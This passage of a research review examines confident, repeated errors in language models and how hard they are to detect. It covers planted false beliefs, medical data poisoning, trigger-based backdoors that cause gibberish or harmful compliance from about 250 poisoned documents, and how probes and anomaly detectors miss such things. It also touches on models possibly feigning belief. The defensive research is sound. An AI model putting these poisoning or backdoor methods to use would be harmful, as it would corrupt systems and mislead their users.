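| *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* | Ten identical samples out of ten | About 12% |
| Darshan and colleagues | Two of three samples share enough words | 16–77% |
| Darshan and colleagues | Two of three samples imply each other | 7–56% |
| Xu and colleagues | More agreement than on the average correct answer | 16–56% |

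The two rows from Darshan and colleagues describe the same responses. Changing only how they matched answers moved between 15% and 47% of the errors in each test from one group to the other.

The choice of confidence measure matters just as much. Xu and colleagues classed 21% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors on TriviaQA as delusions when they used token probability, and 78% when they asked the model to state its confidence. For an early Mistral model, 92% of errors were above the threshold when they used stated confidence. A model that reports nearly the same high confidence for everything will produce figures like these, so they reflect the measure more than any particular false belief.

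Their results broadly support Tan and colleagues on model size. On TriviaQA, Llama's error rate fell from 28.8% with 8 billion parameters to 17.4% with 70 billion, but errors with unusually high agreement rose from 5.8% to 9.2% of all answers. The larger Llama model was also a newer version. Increasing Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters lowered its error rate from 39.8% to 24.7%, but high-agreement errors fell only from 12.8% to 10.4%. These comparisons are rough because the threshold for high agreement depends on each model's correct answers and so differs between models.

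Xu and colleagues also asked models to reconsider their answers, and the models stuck to high-confidence errors more often than to other errors. The researchers then replaced wrong answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the models on the result, but the models still refused less often on questions where they had made high-confidence errors. Neither finding is very surprising, since a high-probability answer is harder to change. But they suggest that asking "Are you sure?" is a poor safeguard against this kind of error.

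Giving Llama 3.1 8B retrieved passages worked better, cutting its high-confidence errors on TriviaQA by 65% and its other errors by 68%.

### Errors that another wording corrects

A model may repeat an error under one wording of a question and answer correctly under another. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate these errors from those a model makes because it lacks the right answer. For each question, they show the model three example questions and then collect six answers, one by greedy decoding and five by random sampling. They count the model as knowing the answer if all six are right and as lacking the knowledge if all six are wrong. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was right all six times on 66.0% of the questions and wrong all six times on 30.6%.

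The researchers then change the prompt around questions that a model has answered correctly six times. Some of the new prompts ask for accuracy, some imitate a hesitant user, and others describe two students taking a test. When one prompt asks for answers that are "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama changes its answer for the national animal of Greenland from polar bear, which is correct, to Arctic fox. Across models and prompts, such changes produce errors on about 4% to 14% of these questions.

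Simhi and colleagues tested whether the two groups of errors differ by steering the models. They added a vector to the models' activations that pointed from wrong answers towards right ones. This corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 5–7% of those made from lack of knowledge. The vector supplies no new facts, so the difference supports their classification.

Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for confidence where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge were confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. But errors made despite knowledge can be a small share of all errors. In the first test, Mistral 7B showed no knowledge of the answer to 31.8% of TriviaQA questions and knew the answer to 64.6%. Realistic prompt changes caused errors on about 5% of the questions it knew, or roughly 3% of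 all questions, and 11–18% of those errors were confident. If the model still failed the questions it had failed before, confident errors despite knowledge would make up between 1% and 2% of all its errors.

A learned falsehood belongs in the other group. If training has taught a model that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and it says so every time, all six answers will be wrong. Simhi and colleagues classify such confident errors as lack of knowledge and mention memorized false information as one possible cause. In the Greenland case, the model had learned the right answer but gave a wrong one when the prompt changed, so false statements about Greenland's national animal in the training data would be a poor explanation.

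In their earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction. They deliberately left out cases in which a model was certain of a wrong answer because it had learned that answer. Using two prompts, one of which imitated a child asking for help with a school project, they found that 10–40% of the errors models made despite knowing the right answer were confident.

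An engineer can detect some errors by asking the same question in several ways. If some wordings bring out the right answer, the answers will disagree and a monitor can flag the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls these errors semantic illusions. Rewording will not reveal an error that appears under every wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) concludes that measuring uncertainty is not enough for such errors, and suggests filtering unreliable training data or checking answers against external sources. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar observation about what it calls stubborn hallucinations, whose statistics resemble those of well-established knowledge.

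### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Tan and colleagues wrote that the causes of self-consistent errors "still require deeper investigation". *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested one possible cause, the step-by-step reasoning that many models now produce before they answer. Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training, so Althoubi used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose users can switch reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Each version answered every question eight times, on five benchmarks of mathematics and other academic subjects.

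The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose six of eight answers are wrong: 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 18. The three 12s contribute 3 × 2 = 6, the two 15s contribute 2 × 1 = 2, and the single 18 contributes nothing. Dividing the total by 6 × 5 = 30 gives an index of 8/30, or about 0.27. The index would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they all differed.

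The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the smaller model. Random choice among the three wrong options would give about 0.33, so the wrong answers were already concentrated with reasoning off.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so their remaining errors were on a smaller and harder set of questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where each version gave at least two wrong answers. The index was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons, though only three of the differences have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The ten original comparisons also come from just two models, so they are not independent. The consistent direction is still good evidence that reasoning raised the index in Qwen3.

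More concentrated errors should weaken majority voting, in which a system samples several answers and returns the most common one, because voting works best when wrong answers scatter. But in Althoubi's figures for one mathematics benchmark, voting cut errors by a quarter both for models with reasoning and for those without it. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models were already about 95% accurate and had little room to improve.

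Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which concentration could do harm. On average, 36.9% of questions had fewer than half their answers right without reasoning, compared with 13.6% with it. On these questions, voting seemed to recover the correct answer less often with reasoning, but there were too few cases to be sure. The fall in errors therefore largely offset the harm to voting.

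Reasoning is a little less favourable for a monitor, because the monitor has to rank the errors that remain. Agreement between samples detected errors slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on the mathematics benchmark that Althoubi used to fit detectors, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. These scores are still useful, but the errors that a monitor misses may now be more uniform.

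Token probability did not solve this problem. Althoubi fitted a detector that combined six signals and examined the weight it gave to the probability of the final answer. For the smaller Qwen3 model, that weight was positive with reasoning off and negative with reasoning on. The negative weight means that, after accounting for the other signals, the detector treated a more probable answer as evidence of error. A plausible explanation is that the model has already reached an answer during its reasoning, so the final probability mostly measures how strongly the reasoning favors that answer. For the larger model, the weight did not change sign.

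### High agreement with low accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 participants in a graduate course asked three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family hard questions and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. The low-temperature effect described above therefore does not explain the results. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so about seven in ten of these errors came with high agreement.

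Agreement correlated positively with a correct majority answer for every model and benchmark, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The most consistent model was slightly less accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, at 48% against 52%. A system that sent uncertain questions to the larger model did worse than one that always used mini.

These answers came without explicit reasoning, and stronger models make fewer errors on the same questions, so 48% is not an estimate for current systems. When mini reasoned step by step, its error rate among high-agreement answers was 28%. In a small check Ding also ran on three Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent and was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6.

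A control experiment shows that some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the science. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than chance, whatever text appeared there. If a model tends to pick a particular letter, 50 samples with the options in one fixed order can agree even though a different order would change the answer. Shuffling the options between samples would replace some of that false agreement with disagreement.

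### What repeated sampling leaves unexplained

Repeated sampling can identify a consistent error but not its cause. In one of Darshan and colleagues' examples, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times they asked what sport Masahito Noto plays. The reference answer is football. This could happen even if no page in the training data connects Noto with baseball. A Japanese name in a question about sport might be enough to produce the same guess each time, so the model could be consistent despite having little data on Noto.

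On PopQA, a dataset of questions about subjects of varying popularity, Darshan and colleagues found that repeated errors tended to concern slightly less popular subjects than scattered errors did (popularity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.41). If repeated errors came mainly from well-covered subjects, they should be more common for popular ones. Popularity is only a rough substitute for the amount of training text, and it does not measure how much of that text is false. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every repeated error as a well-learned myth.

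Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer can depend as much on the model as on the subject. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Of 347 questions that both models got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error and Dream's errors varied on 181, while the reverse happened on only 17. Both models were presumably trained on plenty of text about Dickens, so counting that text would probably not have predicted the difference.

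Some answers counted as repeated errors may not be errors. Ding found GPQA questions whose official answers looked ambiguous or wrong. Another of Darshan and colleagues' examples asks for the religion of St George's Cathedral. Llama replied three times that several cathedrals have that name and that it could not tell which one was meant. Their method counted this sensible answer as a repeated error.

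Xu and colleagues come closest to linking confident errors with training data. They trained models on questions about fictional entities, so that earlier knowledge could not affect the results, and added varying amounts of false data. The rate of high-confidence errors rose with the share of false data, and it rose faster when the false answers agreed with one another than when they differed. The text-counting learner described earlier would behave the same way.

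Some high-confidence errors appeared even when all the training data were correct. Xu and colleagues found that, for each of these errors, an average of 27 training examples paired a similar question with the answer the model wrongly gave. The model seems to have applied an answer that was true for one question to a similar question where it was false. Removing the most similar examples and retraining cut these errors from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers. A comparison with removing random examples would make the explanation more secure. If it is right, a model can make a confident error in a region where its training data are plentiful and true.

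For errors in ordinary language models, researchers would need to search the training data for each false answer. That is possible for Olmo 3, one of the model families in Althoubi's study, because its developers have published the data. Someone could collect its repeated errors and count how often the false answer and the true one are stated in the data. Researchers can also train a chosen falsehood into a model and then test whether a detector finds it.

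## Experiments that plant false beliefs and then try to detect them

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time. They chose the claims and produced the training text themselves, so they knew what was false and how much of the data supported it. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the claim conflicts with |
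|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
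| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used a language model to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true. They trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim had roughly 20 million tokens of support, and its subject was well covered by design. They compared this method with putting the claim in persuasive instructions to the model, and with editing the model's weights directly to replace one fact with another.

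### How firmly the claims took hold

One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model did more than repeat this claim, Slocum and colleagues asked it for code to control a smart oven, asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim, and asked for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. Models trained on the documents consistently applied the false claims in practical tasks, unless the claims were egregious. The false law of gravity even changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

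The researchers then challenged the claims by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned claims it had only read in its instructions. It mostly kept claims from document training, often defending them with details from the invented documents. It abandoned egregious claims more easily. For example, after training on the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

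Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3 32B and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, while prompting it to look for contradictions with other facts. None consistently reduced its support for the false claims. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself. That is short for current reasoning models, so the result may not apply to them.

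These tests measured how often a model's answers fitted a false claim, not how uncertain the model was. But if nearly all of its answers support the same claim, there is little disagreement among them. Semantic entropy should therefore be low for most of the claims that were successfully planted, which would make them confident errors.

A model might also only be pretending to believe a planted claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that training a model on such documents does not settle what it believes. Researchers still have to establish that with the same methods they would use for any other belief, and role-play and changes of context can mislead them. Slocum and colleagues tested simple pretending by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. The model supported the claim when asked about it directly, but was much worse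 at maintaining it when also told to examine its own reasoning. The document-trained models did not get worse in this way, so they were probably doing more than pretending. The gravity case shows that context still mattered for some claims.

### What truth probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations, using 200 general-knowledge questions, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The most egregious claims were the only clear exception. A monitor built on this probe would therefore accept the wrong baking temperature and flag the right one. The probe detects what the model represents as true, so it can help catch a model that states something it represents as false, but not one that has learned the falsehood.

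They then tried a stricter test, called adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a new probe on labelled examples from 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from simply detecting which topics had appeared in the recent training.

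This probe identified most of the false claims. It missed every claim about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found no single direction in the model's activations that separated these missed claims from genuine knowledge.

There were only about five claims per grade, so the pattern is clearer than the exact numbers. The claims about later events were also easy to implant, because most were denials that something surprising had happened, and the original model already gave the false answer often.

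Even the successful detections may be partly due to the artificial documents. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe reacted partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A probe could have learned to detect that difference in tone even if the model did not represent the claims as false.

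### Myths that fit everything else

A claim's plausibility predicted how well training implanted it. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's own 1-to-10 plausibility ratings were a weaker predictor.

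Some of this supports the earlier argument that a falsehood can be detectable because it conflicts with other things in the data. The belief in an inverse cube law was fragile, and such a law conflicts with much of physics. The arthritis myth conflicts with very little that people often write about, since joints do wear out and a cracking noise sounds like damage. A falsehood like this should be easy for a model to learn and hard for a probe to separate from the truth. It also reaches the model through ordinary human writing during pretraining, without the odd tone that may have helped the adversarial probe.

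People have published corrections of well-known myths, but not of most of the implanted claims. This may partly explain why Cho and colleagues' probes, which learned from labelled answers, did so well on TruthfulQA. The hardest case is a plausible falsehood that nobody has yet corrected. The implanted claims about recent events come closest to it, and they are the ones that both kinds of probe missed.

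The experiments also bear on whether a model can avoid believing a falsehood by giving more weight to reliable sources. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all. This had no clear effect on how well the model came to believe the claims. But all the documents for a claim agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one. When sources conflict, a model might still favor the reliable ones to some extent.

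### A tiny share of the corpus can be a large share of the subject

In this kind of training, half of the documents supported a single claim. Slocum and colleagues found that support for the claim usually emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, any one falsehood is mixed into a huge amount of unrelated text.

However, the amount of unrelated text may not matter much. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 1,000 describe a drug accurately and 2,000 repeat a falsehood about it. The false documents are 0.002% of the corpus but 67% of the documents about the drug. Only the 67% would affect the text-counting learner described earlier, because it learns nothing about the drug from documents on other subjects.

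*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical misinformation. It simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, and found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens produced models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's result for vaccine misinformation, where replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 articles, led to 4.8% more harmful content. In all the poisoning experiments, the corrupted models matched clean ones on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models.

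The benchmark scores stayed the same partly because a general medical exam has few questions about any one poisoned subject, so even a large error on that subject would hardly change the average. The models were also small, with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, and probably knew too little medicine for their scores to fall much. A developer who relied on these tests would not have noticed the problem.

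Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how corpus size affects a backdoor. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

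| Experiment | Planted tokens | All training tokens | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | 1 million | 100 billion | 0.001% |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet backdooring it took no more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Without the trigger, the backdoored models behaved normally.

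A likely explanation is that the clean text did not contain the trigger, so the poisoned documents were the only data on what follows it, however large the corpus grew. A false belief about vaccines is different because a larger corpus also contains more accurate text about vaccines. The study therefore does not show that 250 web pages could persuade any model of any falsehood. They are more likely to matter for a subject that few other pages mention, like the obscure claims that Pravda sites spread.

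### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, rather than looking for the misinformation inside the model. GPT-4 broke each passage into simple statements linking two concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Another model matched those concepts to the closest ones in the graph. If the graph did not contain the stated relation, the system treated the statement as potentially harmful.

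The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful content caught) and precision (the share of flagged content that is harmful). These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

The result depends heavily on how complete the graph is. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the main graph contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations. The researchers also tried a second graph, which contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relations in their test, so a checker based on it would reject almost nine in ten correct statements. Such graphs also rarely record negative facts, so a statement that a drug does *not* treat a disease needs separate handling.

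The graph check also measures coverage, but in a source that the attacker did not control. Software had compiled the main graph from PubMed's abstracts and full papers. Those same collections supply most of the medical concepts in The Pile, so the models had already trained on much of the evidence that could expose their errors. The check added a decision to trust medical papers over web pages. If the papers repeated a mistake, the graph would probably contain it too.

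### Looking for poisoned examples in the training data

Another approach is to remove poisoned examples from the training data. Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a model's internal features, a property called latent separability. An engineer trains a model on the suspect data, records its features for each example, and looks for a cluster or direction that separates some examples from the rest. This often works for simple image backdoors, because a model that has learned to use the trigger as a shortcut processes images containing it differently from clean ones.

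The assumption can fail. An attacker who knows about the defence can design poisoned examples whose features overlap with those of clean ones. It may also fail without any such effort, since a false statement about a common subject shares most of its content with true statements about it. (Masking creates a further problem for detectors that look for isolated points.)

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no defence can avoid assumptions of this kind. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing any labels. A classifier trained on the altered dataset was more likely to answer "cat" when they put a hat on some other animal or object. This is a backdoor, but a dataset could easily contain many cats in hats by chance. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball",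 although nobody had tampered with its training data.

The planted hat differs from the natural tennis ball in that someone added it on purpose, which can't be seen in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. The argument has the same form as the one about two worlds with identical training data.

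### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues reply to their own argument with an assumption that they find easier to defend, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with some feature when exactly k training images contain it. For a backdoor, this output could be the model's confidence in the label the attacker wants. The strength of the feature is then

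s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more image with that feature. An effective backdoor must have a large effect at some value of k, because the model does not respond to the trigger without poisoned images and responds reliably with them. If another feature with as many examples were stronger, an attacker could have used that one to better effect.

The researchers trained 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 images to estimate these effects. They searched for a group of training images that strongly reinforced one another, removed the most suspicious images and trained a new model on the rest. The table shows the new model's accuracy on images containing the trigger, for three of their eight attacks. Accuracy was about 87% without an attack.

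| Defence | Labels changed, 1.5% of images poisoned | Labels unchanged, 5% poisoned | Labels unchanged, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 20% | 51% | 57% |
| SPECTRE | 20% | 51% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 31% | 86% | 72% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86% | 86% | 71% |
| Strongest feature | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Activation clustering, SPECTRE and spectral signatures all rely on latent separability, and they had almost no effect on some attacks. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model with clean ones. It did slightly better than the strongest-feature method on six of the eight attacks, but much worse on the last one in the table. The strongest-feature method was more consistent, but it required training a very large number of models.

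In one of the eight settings, the assumption about strength failed at first. The attack had poisoned 5% of the images, and half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and an estimate based on it separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.61. When the researchers trained on random 30% samples instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

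The same thing would happen with a widely repeated myth. If nine of the first ten texts assert it, one more assertion raises the text-counting learner's estimate by about 0.013. If 900 of the first thousand assert it, one more raises the estimate by only 0.0001. The most thoroughly learned falsehoods may therefore look weak unless researchers retrain on much smaller samples. Removing the strongest feature is also a risky way to clean text, because many strong patterns in it are true. The method looks for what influences the model most, which may not be what an attacker planted.

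### Treating stability as a warning

Some backdoor defences treat low uncertainty as a warning sign, whereas most monitors treat it as reassuring. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) expected image classifiers to be unusually certain about poisoned training images, because a trigger is a simple pattern that a model learns easily. They measured how much the classifier's confidence varied from run to run under dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. This worked when the trigger was a visible patch. For a subtler attack that warps the whole image, the classifier was sometimes at least as uncertain about the poisoned images as about the clean ones.

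A related measure, how much dropout changes the classifier's predictions, worked better. With enough dropout, the classifier changed its label for clean images roughly 80% of the time, but almost never for poisoned images. Li and colleagues therefore flag images whose predictions barely change. They need a small set of clean images, which can be unlabelled, to set the level of dropout.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A backdoored model that has seen the attacker's chosen sentence thousands of times tends to reproduce it with almost all the probability on each successive word, whereas ordinary text usually has points where several continuations are reasonable. ConfGuard flags an output when the model gives its top choice a probability above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. Across three models and five kinds of attack, it caught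 nearly every backdoored output in most settings, with few false alarms.

A false belief does not usually leave this trace. "You may develop arthritis" is too short to trigger the alarm, and a model can word the same myth in many ways. Shortening the window would not help, because models also give well-known true answers, such as the name of Portugal's national music, with great confidence. Extreme stability is suspicious only in a sentence that a model has no good reason to know by heart.

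### Detecting unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag answers that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the answers look normal. This aim is broader than finding backdoors. The detector learns what is usual from a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to work properly.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models that had learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

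No detector worked for every model and task. Detectors based on activations had average AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most did well on arithmetic, but for Llama they were close to chance on questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text.

One detector, which was close to an uncertainty measure, reworded each question to suggest an answer and recorded how far the model's own answer moved. Its average AUROC for distinguishing when the model was following the faulty rule from when it was answering properly was 0.51, so the model was about as steady in both cases. On the same task, a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements did a little better, at 0.64. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, but restricting the test to questions where the two rules give different answers did not improve either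 score.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much stronger results with a method that does not use activations. They make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each one affects its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given answer. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. For a new input, the method calculates how closely the loss on the model's own answer follows the losses on the trusted examples. A low average correlation means the trusted examples do not explain the answer well.

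The method separated backdoored from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every language-model test. In one test, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, which has no fixed wording to detect. The Mahalanobis distance between activations scored only 0.55 on this test, while the new method scored 0.98. When the researchers trained a model to make its activations for the two kinds of input hard to tell apart, the distance scored 0.66 and the new method scored 1.00. The method needs far more computation than a distance score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm warnings from detectors that need less.

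They did not test it on false beliefs like those Slocum and colleagues implanted. If a model recalls the arthritis myth in the same way as it recalls true medical facts, its loss on the myth should rise and fall with its loss on those facts, and the method would accept the false answer. The trusted set can also contain the myth, because whoever assembles it has to know which examples are sound, and someone who believes the myth might include it.

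### Rare triggers and common subjects

Much of the success in detecting planted behaviour comes from backdoors, whose triggers a detector can look for when the model is used. A strange code word makes an input look unusual, so a novelty signal may catch it. But novelty has to be measured against clean data, because the poisoned training set also contains the trigger.

Even then, the results can be poor. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a check on perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. Averaged over five attacks on one question-answering dataset, it flagged 89% of the backdoored cases but also 53% of the clean ones. On a set of chat conversations, it flagged 54% of the backdoored cases and 15% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues also describe attacks triggered by common words, such as a politician's name, so that ordinary users set them off without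 knowing it.

A false belief about a common subject needs no trigger phrase to affect the model's answers. A question about vaccine safety is no more unusual when somebody has poisoned the training data, so a novelty signal is unlikely to flag it. Such a belief is in one respect easier to find than a backdoor, because testers are unlikely to guess a secret phrase but can ask about vaccines, and they will notice the error if they already know the right answer.

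## Whether a second model or an outside source catches the error

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a second model may give a different one. Developers choose different training text and correct different mistakes, so their models should not all learn the same falsehoods, and a monitor could flag questions on which two models disagree. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe exploits such differences between models. They found that a second model consistently repeated only 9.6% of the first model's self-consistent errors, which suggests that checking against a second model would expose most of them. Other studies find much more overlap between models' mistakes.

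The argument about two worlds with identical training data gives a reason to expect two models to share errors about common myths. It applies to both models if D is everything that either trained on. If that text is the same whether or not knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, the pattern of agreement between the models is the same too. A second model therefore helps most when its developers had information that the first model's developers lacked. But developers who use the same public web will often have much the same text about a popular myth.

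### How often two models make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

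The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Disagreement exposes a fraction 1 − FA/min(p₁, p₂) of the better model's errors.

For example, take error rates of 10% and 5%. The square root is then about 0.065.

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
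|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

Even a modest correlation between two accurate models' errors greatly increases how often they err together, because they would rarely do so by chance. The second model's accuracy matters too. A second model that made fully independent errors but accepted 22% of the false claims would leave false agreement at 2.2%, the same as the model that accepts 5% with a correlation of 0.26.

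### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations shown in the table, 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. One contains simple factual statements, one is TruthfulQA, and the others ask about short passages, logical inference and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that had it.

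Gorbett and colleagues recorded each model's verdict both as the probability that it answered "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true and with a probe on its activations. In their raw answers, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims, partly because the models said yes too readily. When the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, false agreement fell to 13.3%. With a simple probe based on the average activations for true and false claims, it was 9.1%.

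The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, or 39% for probes fitted by logistic regression.

Pairing models from different families helped very little. With the simple probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the logistic probes, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%), partly because two families had only one model each, both relatively inaccurate, and these could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those two models, the logistic probes' false agreement was 8.4% in both groups. About half of all false agreement came from the chance overlap p₁p₂, which changing families doesn't reduce. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an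 engineer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

The TruthfulQA results are the most relevant to myths. False agreement between the models' answers on that dataset was 21.0% after the threshold adjustment, well above the 13.3% average. The correlation between errors was 0.24, almost the same as the average of 0.25, so the extra false agreement came mainly from higher error rates. Shared myths could still be the cause, because when nearly every question concerns a myth, a shared tendency to accept myths raises both models' error rates but not necessarily the correlation between their errors within the dataset.

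### Contradictions as evidence of shared error

Computing false agreement requires labels showing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also derive a lower bound on it, the consistency floor, that doesn't need those labels. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

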